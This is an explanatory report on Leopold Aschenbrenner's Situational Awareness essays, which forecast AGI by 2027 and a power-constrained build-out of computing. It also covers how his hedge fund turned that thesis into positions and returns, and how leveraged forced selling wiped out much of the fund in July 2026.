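# The investment thesis of Situational Awareness LP and its source in the Situational Awareness essays

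## What did the 2024 essays claim about AI, computing and power?

Leopold Aschenbrenner is an investor and former AI researcher who grew up in Germany. He graduated from Columbia University at 19 and worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity that collapsed along with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange in 2022. He then joined the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The official reason was that he had leaked internal information, but he blames a memo he wrote about the company's poor security (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…*). Two months later he published a 165-page series of essays online and launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, to invest based on their argument.

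The essays forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work of skilled people, by about 2027. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would follow by the end of the decade. Aschenbrenner (2024) says in *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* that the material came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Much of the series concerns espionage, China and the control of superintelligent machines. The narrower argument an investor could use is that more computing makes better models, better models earn revenue, the revenue pays for bigger clusters of chips, and the clusters run short of electricity.

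### Counting orders of magnitude

The 2027 date comes from a calculation in Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so a hundredfold gain is two OOMs and a threefold gain is about half of one. He counts OOMs of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the algorithms. For example, a training method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the computation raises effective compute by one OOM without any additional chips.

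The computation used to train leading AI systems had grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year for a decade and a half. Estimates from the research group Epoch AI imply that GPT-4 (2023) took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 (2019). The best data on algorithmic progress come from ImageNet, a test of image recognition, where the computation needed for a given score fell by about 0.5 OOMs a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars, partly because the leading labs had stopped publishing their methods. Together, the two trends amount to about one OOM a year, or a factor of about 10,000 over four years.

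Aschenbrenner's own figure is higher. He expected 3 to 6 OOMs by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, a factor of 100,000. The surplus comes from a judgement about spending: he thought two further OOMs of raw computing "very likely" and three plausible, on top of about two from algorithms. (Some of the gap is a matter of dating. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, more than five years before the end of 2027, so a plain OOM a year from that point would also give about five.)

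Five orders of magnitude (OOMs) matter because the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was 4.5 to 6 OOMs. Aschenbrenner compares that jump to going from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. By that reasoning, another jump of the same size should reach the level of a PhD or a working expert. But nobody had shown that equal increases in computing produce equal advances in school level, and Aschenbrenner calls the analogy highly imperfect.

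Aschenbrenner also describes a gain he could not put on the scale, which he calls "unhobbling". This means turning a raw model that predicts text into an agent that does a job. Models had already improved a good deal this way, through training on human feedback, writing out their reasoning step by step, and using tools. On one set of agent tasks from the evaluation group METR, the same underlying GPT-4 went from 5% to nearly 40% as people built better training and software around it. But it still could not work alone for long. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning, which he equates to a few minutes of human thought; millions of tokens would equate to months. He assumed that modest algorithmic advances might close that gap. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast released with the essays, he guessed that this would take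 between six months and three years.

The forecast of "AGI by 2027" therefore depends on the trends continuing, the school-age analogy holding and the unhobbling working. Aschenbrenner's test for AGI is also demanding, since the system has to do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. He recognized that the labs were running out of text, the most obvious way for the forecast to fail. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a standard scrape of the internet contained only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. He granted "a very real chance things stall out", but pointed to the optimism of insiders, whose results were secret, and to deep learning's record of overcoming earlier obstacles. These are reasons to bet on a solution, but they don't establish a trend that can be extrapolated. Within two months, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and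 National Security* that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed further scrutiny.

The step beyond AGI is more speculative still. In Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner supposes that the labs could run the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers, which would compress a decade of algorithmic progress, 5 OOMs or more, into a year. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He considers limited computing for experiments the most important constraint, and sketches a slower version in which the tenfold speed-up arrives only in 2028 or 2029. For an investor, this means that demand for chips would not level off once AGI arrived. But he also expected progress to slow sharply after the early 2030s, because spending cannot keep multiplying tenfold for long. If this decade's scale-up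 did not produce AGI, he thought it might be a long way off.

### From models to clusters

A training cluster is a very large group of linked AI chips that a lab uses to train one model. Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* starts from GPT-4's cluster and projects growth of half an order of magnitude a year, which means roughly tripling each year. The chip count is in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's standard AI processor at the time.

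| Year | Growth since GPT-4 | H100 equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| ~2024 | +1 OOM | ~100,000 | billions | ~100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| ~2026 | +2 OOMs | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW | Hoover Dam, or a large nuclear reactor |
| ~2028 | +3 OOMs | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW | a small or medium US state |
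| ~2030 | +4 OOMs | ~100 million | over $1 trillion | ~100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

The chip column is pure extrapolation, but for the cost column Aschenbrenner also assumes that computing per dollar improves by about 35% a year. Ten thousand H100s at $25,000 each, doubled to cover the building, power, cooling and networking, cost $500 million. Ten thousand times that would be $5 trillion, which the assumed improvement reduces to about $1 trillion. For power, he allows 1 kilowatt per H100 equivalent through 2030 because he expected only limited gains in energy efficiency. He thought that if a breakthrough did come, the labs would use the same power to do more computing, so the 100-gigawatt figure depends partly on how much computing he expected them to want.

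Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, would probably be enough for AGI, and told Patel that 10 gigawatts was his best guess. The trillion-dollar cluster in the last row of the table was for superintelligence, or for AGI if it proved harder to build than expected.

Training clusters are only part of the spending, because companies also need chips to run the finished models for customers. He assumed total spending would double every year ("let's say 2x/year"), a slower rate than the tripling of the largest clusters.

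| Year | World AI investment | Power, as share of US electricity production | Chips, as share of TSMC's current leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ~$150 billion | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| ~2026 | ~$500 billion | 5% | ~25% |
| ~2028 | ~$2 trillion | 20% | ~100% |
| ~2030 | ~$8 trillion | 100% | four times |

That path passes $1 trillion a year in 2027. He cited as support a forecast by the chipmaker AMD that the market for AI accelerators would be $400 billion that year, which he took to imply more than $700 billion in total AI spending.

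To estimate whether AI could earn enough to pay for this spending, Aschenbrenner extrapolates from two reports of OpenAI's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), which put it at $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024. If revenue kept doubling every six months, it would reach $10 billion around the start of 2025 and $100 billion around the middle of 2026. He calls this extrapolation very naive, and he ends up applying the $100 billion figure to a company like Google or Microsoft instead of OpenAI. To check whether the figure is plausible, he considers the 350 million or so paying subscribers to Microsoft Office. If a third of them bought an AI add-on at $100 a month, it would bring in about $140 billion a year. He says the first $10 trillion company might follow soon after a company reaches $100 billion in AI revenue.

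He concedes in a footnote that the forecast's weak point is how slowly businesses adopt new technology. Early models take a lot of tedious work to fit into a company's routines. He expected a "drop-in remote worker" to arrive before most firms had finished that work, so revenue might jump instead of rising smoothly. The forecast as a whole could still hold if adoption were delayed, but a delay matters more to someone who has to pay for a data centre or hold shares in the meantime.

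### Why electricity and not chips

Aschenbrenner named power as the binding constraint, at least for the big clusters, meaning the input whose shortage limits the whole build-out however plentiful everything else is. Most people in 2024 would have named chips, and his own investment table does not make the case for power obvious: by 2030 it has AI using all of current US electricity production but four times the current leading-edge output of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips. He based his view on how fast each supply can grow. AI used less than a tenth of TSMC's advanced production, so there was room to divert capacity from phones and other products, and TSMC had roughly doubled in five years. He judged it hard but doable for TSMC to expand at least twice as fast, with dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each.

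American electricity generation, by contrast, had grown by barely 5% in a decade. There was little spare capacity, long-term contracts tied up much of the existing supply, and a new nuclear plant takes ten years. The wait for land, permits and power was much longer than the wait for chips, which was about a year. In the near term, though, he expected the tightest limits on making more AI chips to be high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. He added that the power problem would be much easier to solve if labs learned to spread one training run over many sites.

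He proposed meeting the power shortage with natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale, around Pennsylvania, was producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day. That is enough to generate just under 150 gigawatts continuously with ordinary generators, or 250 with more efficient combined-cycle plants, so the region's existing output could in principle power the trillion-dollar cluster. He estimated that supplying the cluster with new gas would take about 1,200 more wells. A rig drills roughly three wells a month, so 40 rigs could drill them in ten months. The Marcellus had about 80 rigs running in 2019, around 40 more than in 2024.

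His estimate is a little optimistic. He says in a footnote that a new well produces about 0.01 billion cubic feet a day, so 1,200 wells would fuel 50 to 83 gigawatts at his own conversion rates. A full 100 gigawatts would need about 1,400 to 2,400 wells, or 12 to 20 months of drilling. This hardly changes the conclusion, because gas supply was never the difficult part. He says it is harder to build enough turbines and generators. He estimates that these would cost about $100 billion and that a combined-cycle plant takes about two years to build, but he doesn't estimate how many turbines manufacturers can make in a year.

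He calls the remaining barriers "entirely self-made", meaning government and tech company climate commitments, environmental review, and the rules for permits and transmission lines. Readers can check the estimates of geology and plant costs, but it is a political assumption that the United States would remove its own rules in time. He feared that otherwise the clusters would go to the Middle East.

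### Mobilisation, and who had noticed

Spending of $1 trillion a year would be about 3% of American GDP. Aschenbrenner compares this with earlier large investments. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. Telecoms companies spent nearly $1 trillion, in today's dollars, on internet infrastructure between 1996 and 2001. British railway investment from 1841 to 1850 totalled about 40% of GDP, equivalent to about $11 trillion over a decade for the United States today. These examples are good evidence that economies can spend on this scale, but no evidence that investors get their money back, and both the railway mania and the telecoms boom ended in crashes.

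If private money ran short, he expected the state to step in. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* predicts that Washington will start taking AI seriously around 2026 or 2027, that the leading labs will merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort by 2027 or 2028, and that Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He bases this on the response to Covid in March 2020, when officials ignored exponential growth for weeks and then shut down the country almost at once. He writes that he spent those weeks buying masks and betting against the stock market.

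Aschenbrenner also argued that markets were underpricing AI because few people saw early where it was heading. He estimated that only a few hundred people had "situational awareness", and that most of them worked at the AI labs or lived in San Francisco. When he presented *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* on his website, he opened by saying that virtually nobody was pricing in what was coming. He ended the chapter on clusters by hinting to shareholders of Nvidia and TSMC that the build-out was "not even close to fully priced in". Goldman quotes him as saying, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x."

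His evidence is weaker here than at any other step of his argument. He notes that Wall Street analysts seemed to expect Nvidia's revenue to reach perhaps $120–130 billion in 2025, when he thought it obvious that it would pass $200 billion. Utilities had raised their five-year forecast of electricity growth from 2.6% to just 4.7%. But these are professional forecasts, and a share price can reflect much higher expectations than analysts publish. He never works out what growth Nvidia's price in June 2024 already implied. The boom was also public knowledge, as Nvidia's data-centre sales had risen from an annual rate of about $14 billion to about $90 billion in a year. So his claim has to be that investors had seen the boom but badly underestimated how long it would last. A governance expert told Goldman that the essays' ideas were "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs". This is consistent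 with a gap between what the labs and everyone else believed, but it doesn't show how much of that gap the market had already closed.

Aschenbrenner had already traded on the gap. Situational Awareness' *V. Parting Thoughts* mentions "going all-in leveraged long Nvidia in early 2023". A long position gains when a price rises, and a short position gains when it falls. Leverage means borrowing, or using derivatives, to hold positions larger than one's own capital, which multiplies both gains and losses. Options are one such derivative. A call gains value when a share rises, and a put gains value when it falls, but a buyer whose prediction comes true only after the option expires can lose the whole stake. Outsiders can follow some of a large fund's positions through the 13F, a quarterly US filing that lists certain US-listed shares and options. It leaves out short sales, borrowing, private stakes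 and most foreign shares.

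## How did the fund turn those claims into trades?

In his June 2024 interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner said his new firm would be "kind of like a brain trust on AI", investing on its forecasts and advising people in power. Patel supplied the better-known description, a think tank inside a hedge fund, repeating a line from a book about the technology investor Peter Thiel's fund. Aschenbrenner remarked that Thiel's fund "blew up" and that being too theoretical was the case against such a venture, then said this was what he would try to build.

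The news outlet The Information, paraphrasing the exchange, described the firm as "a cross between a hedge fund and a think tank" and reported that it would back startups. Caruso quoted the passage on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk. On his personal site, Aschenbrenner promised only "an investment firm focused on AGI". He named four anchor investors: Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The Syz Group put the starting capital at about $225 million in a blog post.

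The fund concentrated on listed companies rather than startups. An investor in the fund told Goldman that Aschenbrenner wanted "the most liquid markets in the world" because AGI would affect the whole economy. In a liquid market, a fund can buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price much. A venture capital stake can tie up money for years and pays off only if the startup does well. Aschenbrenner's plan needed the fund to be able to change its positions, bet against companies, and trade bonds as well as shares, which it could do in public markets.

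### The order of the bets

He told Patel that "the sequence of bets on the way to AGI is actually pretty critical". The sequence began with Nvidia. He called it the only bet of the previous year because only Nvidia had much "AI beta", meaning that its share price was highly sensitive to growth in AI. TSMC made Nvidia's chips, but AI was then only a couple of per cent of its business. If demand for AI chips doubles three times, a company that gets 2% of its revenue from AI grows by 14%, and one that gets 80% from AI grows by 560%. TSMC was forecasting that AI would reach 20% of its revenue by 2027, and at that share the same three doublings would add 140%. So he expected the trade to broaden to TSMC, memory, chip packaging and power. He thought Google would become interesting later, once AI revenue was large enough to matter to a company that size.

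At the end of the sequence, he expected shares to fall and planned "the big bond short". He argues that if people expect to be much richer, they have less reason to save now, while companies want to borrow enormous sums to build. Both push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). Higher rates lower today's value of future profits and the price of existing bonds.

He mentioned the Euler equation, the standard economic model of this choice between spending now and later. Its simplest form is *r* = *ρ* + *θg*, where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is growth, *ρ* is people's impatience and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, the share market is worth 1/(*r* − *g*) times its yearly dividend. For example, if *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 2, the market is worth about 33 times its dividend at 2% growth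 but only about 9 times at 10% growth. If *θ* were below 1, faster growth would raise this multiple instead, so this part of the plan depends on the value of *θ*, which economists dispute. The calculation also applies to the market as a whole, and a company whose own profits grew much faster could still gain.

Patel asked Aschenbrenner how he would avoid the fate of dot-com investors who were right about the internet and wrong about the timing. "Obviously, not blowing up is task number one and two," he said. He accepted that the firm would do badly if AGI did not come within the decade, but it had to survive a few wrong calls along the way, such as a year of stagnation when training text ran short, or revenue arriving later than he expected. He wanted to be very careful about overall risk because there would be surprises nobody had anticipated. He also wanted bets on extreme outcomes, such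 as real interest rates above 10%, if the insurance was cheap. The fund can do both if it buys options with money it can afford to lose, but doing both is much harder if it borrows to hold the positions.

### From the forecast to companies

Situational Awareness says on its website that it forms a "macro picture of AI development" and uses it to look for winners and for companies that AI will disrupt. Investors call this approach top-down because it starts from a view of the world and works down to the assets that view favours, whereas a bottom-up investor starts with a company's accounts. The fund says it combines its macro view with analysis of individual companies.

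The positions below come from public filings and press reports. The Free Press names Nebius and the two software companies, and *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the bet on SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker.

| Claim | Position | Why the price should move |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity limits the build-out | Long Bloom Energy and Vistra | Bloom's fuel cells can generate power on site; Vistra owns power stations that earn more when power is scarce |
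| New grid connections take years | Long Core Scientific, IREN and Cipher Mining | Bitcoin miners already have large connections |
| Demand for computing keeps multiplying | Long CoreWeave and Nebius | Both rent out computing for AI |
| Memory is in short supply | Long SanDisk and SK Hynix | Prices rise faster than factories can expand |
| AI will do office work | Short Salesforce and Intuit | Customers may need fewer software licences, or none |

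Most of the reasoning in the last column is inference. Aschenbrenner has stated the general method and the order of the bets, and The Free Press attributes to him the view that AI models would soon wipe out software and application companies. For power and mining, *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) infers his reasoning from the filings and says only that Aschenbrenner "appears to be betting" on electricity and computing power as the bottlenecks.

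Some rows follow from the essays more closely than others. SK Hynix makes high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and is the kind of memory the essays named as scarce. SanDisk makes flash storage, a different product, so that position needed a further judgement about where shortages would spread. The software shorts are harder to reconcile with the essays' revenue estimate, in which Microsoft earned very large sums by selling an AI add-on to existing Office customers. An established software company can sell the AI itself, so the short works only against companies that can't.

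Many steps link the essays' forecast to Core Scientific's share price. The company ran large Bitcoin-mining sites that used a lot of power. If the essays are right, AI labs want clusters that draw hundreds of megawatts, and they can get chips in about a year but may wait much longer for power. A miner with a working grid connection can offer them power sooner.

The essays' assumptions give a rough estimate of what getting power a year sooner is worth. A 100-megawatt site can run about 100,000 H100 equivalents, which cost $2.5 billion at $25,000 each. If computing per dollar improves by 35% a year, the same computing costs about a quarter less a year later, so chips that sit idle for that year lose roughly $650 million in value. Gas generators for the site would cost only about $100 million at the essays' prices. A lab with chips on order should therefore be willing to pay far more than the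 ordinary price of electricity to get power a year sooner. A Bitcoin miner that already has power can replace its uncertain Bitcoin income with a long lease to an AI company, which raises its expected profits.

In July 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, announced a deal to buy Core Scientific. This is some evidence for this step, because it suggests that CoreWeave valued such sites. But the miner still has to pay to convert its buildings, its tenant has to stay solvent for the length of the lease, and other miners can offer their sites too, which pushes rents down. The last step is whether the share price already reflects all of this, which investors can't tell from a forecast of AI progress, however accurate.

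### How the portfolio changed

The early filings fit the essays less neatly than the table does. In the first quarter of 2025 the fund disclosed about $459 million of call options on Intel, an American chipmaker. Intel's shares climbed that summer after the US government invested in the company, and Nvidia later took a $5 billion stake. The government's investment loosely fits the essays' expectation that Washington would step in, but an investor could not have picked Intel, or the timing, by counting orders of magnitude. Goldman notes that some observers wondered whether the early results came from skill or timing. The filing for June 2025 also listed Broadcom, Vistra and Core Scientific.

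By the end of 2025, the fund's disclosed holdings totalled about $5.5 billion, with Bloom Energy the largest. The fund had also bought or added to CoreWeave and Cipher Mining. So the portfolio had moved towards the shortage described as most important in the essays.

The filing for March 2026 made it look as if Aschenbrenner had turned against the build-out, which he had told Nvidia's shareholders was nowhere near fully priced in. The total had jumped to $13.68 billion, and *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) lists put options on Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Oracle, Micron, ASML, Intel, TSMC, Corning and a fund that tracks the whole chip sector.

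The headline total is misleading because a 13F counts an option at the value of the shares it covers, not at the price the fund paid. Arkolith's *Situational Awareness Partners LP* splits the total into $3.9 billion of shares, $1.4 billion of calls and $8.5 billion of puts. The puts alone exceed the $8.2 billion increase since December. The Nvidia entry in Equibles' *Situational Awareness LP* works out at about $174 a unit, which is the price of a share, and an option normally costs a fraction of that. So the fund had not spent $8.5 billion betting against chips, and the filing doesn't show how much it did spend.

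A believer in AGI might buy these puts for several reasons, including insurance. Suppose a fund owns $100 of Bloom Energy and pays $8 for a put that lets it sell $100 of Nvidia shares at today's price. If all AI shares fall by 30%, the $30 gain on the put cancels the loss on Bloom, and the fund loses only the $8. If both companies rise by 30%, the put expires worthless and the fund still makes $22. If a power shortage keeps customers from plugging in the chips they want, Bloom might rise by 30% while Nvidia falls by 10%, and the fund makes $32. In that last case, the put also serves as a bet that profits will move from the chipmaker to whoever controls the scarcer input.

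A simpler possibility is that he thought Nvidia's share price already reflected its prospects. He had told Patel in 2024 that the Nvidia trade was "obvious now". The fund might also have sold other options against the puts, which would not appear in a 13F. The Situational Awareness LP 13F tracker, a newsletter, described the portfolio as the same thesis with more explicit hedging. That seems the most natural reading, because the fund kept large holdings in power and AI infrastructure, but it is still a guess about motive. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he later said he expects Nvidia to lose its moat, meaning its protection from competitors. He wrote that letter about six months after the filing, so it can't establish what he thought in March.

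The changes in the fund's shareholdings got less attention. The fund had sold all its shares in Cipher Mining and in EQT, which produces gas from the Marcellus shale, the source the essays proposed for fueling the trillion-dollar cluster. Perhaps Aschenbrenner had concluded that gas itself would not be scarce, as his own figures implied. Blarkad's *Situational Awareness LP* shows that the value of the fund's SanDisk shares nearly tripled over the quarter, rising by $474 million, with smaller increases for CoreWeave and several miners.

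By the end of June the SanDisk line had reached $5.67 billion. Equibles adds shares and options together, so the figure may include calls, but about 70% of the units were already there in March. The Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and AMD lines had gone, and so had the chip-sector fund. Whatever protection those puts gave, the fund no longer had it in that form a few weeks before the July losses. It may have replaced them with short sales or private contracts, which a 13F does not cover. (The Free Press lists the chip-sector fund among the things Aschenbrenner loaded up on. The March filing shows puts on it and the June filing doesn't list it at all, so that description doesn't match either one.)

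### Returns to June 2026

The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, compared with 6% for the S&P 500 (PYMNTS, *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*). Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026) reports gains of 33% and 56% in the third and fourth quarters of 2025, and 439% in the first half of 2026. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) supports the last figure. To lose 65% in a quarter and still be up 88.5% for the year, the fund must have been worth about 5.4 times its starting value before the loss, a gain of about 439%.

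Put together, these returns would have turned $1 at the start of 2025 into about $16 by the end of June 2026.

Varun gives a 67% gain for the second quarter of 2025, so a 47% gain for the half-year means that the fund lost about 12% in the first quarter. During that quarter, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model, and AI shares sold off. Graham Duncan, an investor in the fund and an adviser to it, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and his director of research, Carl Shulman, had been following DeepSeek and bought while others panicked. Duncan says this established Aschenbrenner's reputation. Buying may well have been a good decision, but the fund still lost money that quarter.

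The Free Press cites a Wall Street Journal report that the fund was up 270% in the first five months of 2026. To reach 439% by the end of June, it had to gain roughly another 46% in June alone. No forecast about 2027 changed nearly that much that month. Returns of that size come from a concentrated portfolio and, in this case, a lot of borrowing.

The gains are good evidence that the market had undervalued at least some of the companies that supply AI, because the fund made money in several different kinds of company and began investing before most investors were looking for them. The gains are weaker evidence for AGI by 2027, because the same shares would have risen if companies had simply spent far more on data centres than analysts expected. Some of the gains may also come from people copying the fund. Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, whom Varun quotes, says that buying data-centre suppliers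 and betting against vulnerable software companies became known in financial circles as the "Leopold trade".

### Profiting from the race

Aschenbrenner warned in the essays that a race to superintelligence could leave little room for safety, and the fund makes money if the race speeds up. Messinger, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum when the fund launched, said the idea made them nervous but expected the essays' influence on governments to matter more than the fund. Some of Aschenbrenner's former colleagues were harsher. One told Goldman that Aschenbrenner either no longer thinks the existential risk is a big deal "or he is arguably being disingenuous". A former strategist in the effective altruism movement objected that talk of a race "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy", and that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital".

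Aschenbrenner has a conflict of interest, because his essays urged the United States to remove rules that slow the building of power plants and data centres, and his fund went on to invest in companies that would benefit. Two of the fund's first backers, Friedman and Gross, later took senior AI jobs at Meta, where Gross helps to run the team that builds computing infrastructure. Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to the head of Anthropic, in which the fund has a stake. None of this shows that he shaped his forecast to suit his portfolio. The essays' website discloses the firm and its backers, but he still stands to gain from the policies he recommended.

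Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic and a friend of Aschenbrenner's, defended the fund to Goldman as a "theory of change", because putting his own money behind his forecast gets Aschenbrenner a hearing from people who would ignore another essay. A spokesperson says that almost all of his net worth is in the fund. Aschenbrenner told Patel that most people who saw AGI coming worked at the labs and could not speak freely, and that the firm would give him independence. This is a decent answer to the charge that he doesn't believe what he says, but a poor one to the worry about incentives, because he still has a stake in the share prices of the labs' suppliers. He also repeated to Patel a friend's joke that the firm was a perfect hedge for him: if AGI came, his skills would lose their value but he would be rich, and if it didn't, he would still be young and clever. The joke leaves out the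 possibility that worried his critics, which is that AGI arrives and turns out badly.

A better reply is that when the fund buys existing shares in Vistra, it pays another shareholder, and Vistra gets no money to build with. A few billion dollars is also small beside the hundreds of billions that technology companies were spending on AI. This reply works well for large, established companies, but less well for the miners and CoreWeave, which need outside money to expand and can raise it more cheaply when their share prices are high. A well-known buyer with many imitators could plausibly speed up their construction, though nobody has measured by how much.

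## What did the losses of July 2026 show about the thesis?

By most accounts the fund had about $45 billion at the start of July 2026. Memory and data-centre shares then fell sharply, as investors worried that companies were spending heavily on AI without clear returns. Varma (2026), in *Trading 000*, calculates from closing prices that between 30 June and 29 July SanDisk fell 55%, Nebius and Bloom Energy each fell 46%, CoreWeave fell 39% and IREN fell 36%.

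On 24 July Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that the sell-off was creating some of the best opportunities since early 2025. He also asked them for more capital, according to Baijal's *The Situational Awareness Collapse*. Meanwhile, the banks that had lent to the fund were checking on it daily instead of weekly, according to bitfinance's *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader*. They issued margin calls (demands for more collateral), and the fund sold shares to meet them, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and shorted the same shares, expecting more forced sales.

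By Wednesday 29 July, Aschenbrenner was also trying to sell private stakes, including $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares, but that deal failed. Before the market opened on Thursday, Ken Griffin's hedge fund firm, Citadel, bought most of the public portfolio at more than 10% below market value. The Financial Times put the sale at about $16 billion and the New York Times at about $20 billion. A 10% discount on $16 billion of shares is $1.6 billion. Aschenbrenner used the cash to repay his lenders.

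In a letter that day, he told investors that the fund had lost 67% in July and no longer had any borrowing. He compared the episode to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability", as Sen and Saini (2026) report for Reuters. The comparison is fair, except that the fund's own investors mostly couldn't withdraw their money. The run came from lenders and from traders betting on what the lenders would do.

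### What the fund lost

An investor who had $100 in the fund on 1 January had about $539 at the end of June. July's 67% loss cut that to $178, close to the 80% year-to-date gain reported in the letter. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reports that at the end of September the fund was down 65% for the quarter and up 88.5% for the year, which makes $189. So the fund gained about 6% over August and September, and it would have to nearly triple to return to its value at the end of June.

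Only investors who were in the fund on 1 January made the 88.5% gain. Someone who joined at the end of May, when the fund was up 270%, had lost about half their money by the end of September. The trading firm Jane Street said the July losses left its stake flat for the year (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*), so it had probably invested some of its money after January.

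The dollar figures are less consistent. Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, reports that the fund told investors it had lost an estimated $30 billion. That is 67% of $45 billion and should have left $15 billion. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, puts the remainder at around $10 billion, and The Free Press puts the loss at roughly $35 billion. The New York Times reported a lower peak of about $30 billion, with about $8 billion left. These accounts may be counting different things, and the fund has published nothing that shows which is right.

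The holdings in the fund's 13F filings fell even further, from $20.24 billion at the end of June to $1.58 billion at the end of September. That 92% drop doesn't measure the loss, because a 13F lists shares but leaves out the cash from selling them and the fund's debt. Suppose a fund has $10 of its own and borrows $30 to buy $40 of shares. If it sells them all for $40 and repays the loan, its 13F goes from $40 to nothing, but it still has its $10. Options may also have inflated the June total, and neither filing includes the Anthropic stake, because Anthropic was still private at the end of September.

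### How borrowing multiplied the fall

Journalists have described the fund's leverage inconsistently. Roytburg writes that Aschenbrenner had leverage of three to four times, but also that he borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. A fund that borrows $3 for each dollar of capital owns $4 of shares, so the second description means exposure of four to five times capital. Son reports leverage of "up to 400%", which could mean either. The table uses invented round numbers and ignores interest and trading costs.

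| Shares held per $100 of own capital | Borrowed | Capital left after a 10% fall | Capital left after a 20% fall | Fall that wipes out the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | $90 | $80 | 100% |
| $300 | $200 | $70 | $40 | 33% |
| $400 | $300 | $60 | $20 | 25% |
| $500 | $400 | $50 | $0 | 20% |

With threefold exposure a 20% fall takes 60% of the capital, and with fourfold exposure it takes 80%.

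The problem gets worse as prices fall. In the $400 row, a 10% fall leaves the fund with $360 of shares, $300 of debt and $60 of capital. Its shares are now worth six times its capital, up from four. To get back to four, it has to sell $120 of shares, a third of what it holds, while everyone can see the price dropping.

The same arithmetic encourages buying as prices rise. After a 10% rise, the fund has $440 of shares and $140 of capital, so a manager who wants to keep holdings at four times capital borrows another $120 to buy more shares. Varma credits the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine with this point. A manager who follows the rule through a two-year boom will have the largest holdings and the most debt when prices peak.

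The reported leverage can't have applied to the whole fund for the whole month, though. Every stock on Varma's list fell by at least 36%, and a fund with fourfold exposure to them would have been wiped out by a 25% fall. The fund must have borrowed against only part of its assets or cut its positions as prices fell, and probably did both. Son's source said that about a third of the holdings just before the sale were private stakes, mostly in Anthropic, which had no daily market price.

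Some of the risk was visible before the losses. Barclays turned the fund away when it sought more borrowing capacity near the peak, because the bank was worried about its exposure to a single sector. The fund also told investors in its documents that it would set no limit on leverage or concentration (both details come from press reports that Varma collects). But the fund used four main lenders, and bitfinance points out that each saw only its own part of the borrowing.

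### Why the hedges failed

Aschenbrenner's fund held shares in power, memory and cloud computing companies, betting on a shortage of each. These bets all depend on the same few technology companies continuing to build data centres. If those companies cut their plans, they will need fewer fuel cells, less flash storage and less rented computing at the same time.

The shares also had many of the same owners. Investors had bought them because they were rising, which is called momentum investing, and some had copied the holdings listed in the fund's filings. According to figures Varma cites from the brokerage BTIG, a Morgan Stanley index of momentum shares fell 17.4% in four trading days, its worst such fall on record, while the S&P 500 fell 2.3%. The fund's size made the losses worse. Streetwise Professor, a finance blog, compares it with Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly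 collapsed in 1998. A fund that big pushes prices down when it sells, and its unrelated holdings start to fall together because it is selling all of them.

The puts that disappeared from the filings before July might have helped a little. Puts on the chip sector fund could have made money, since the sector had its worst month since 2002. Nvidia ended the month slightly up, so puts on it would have been no use.

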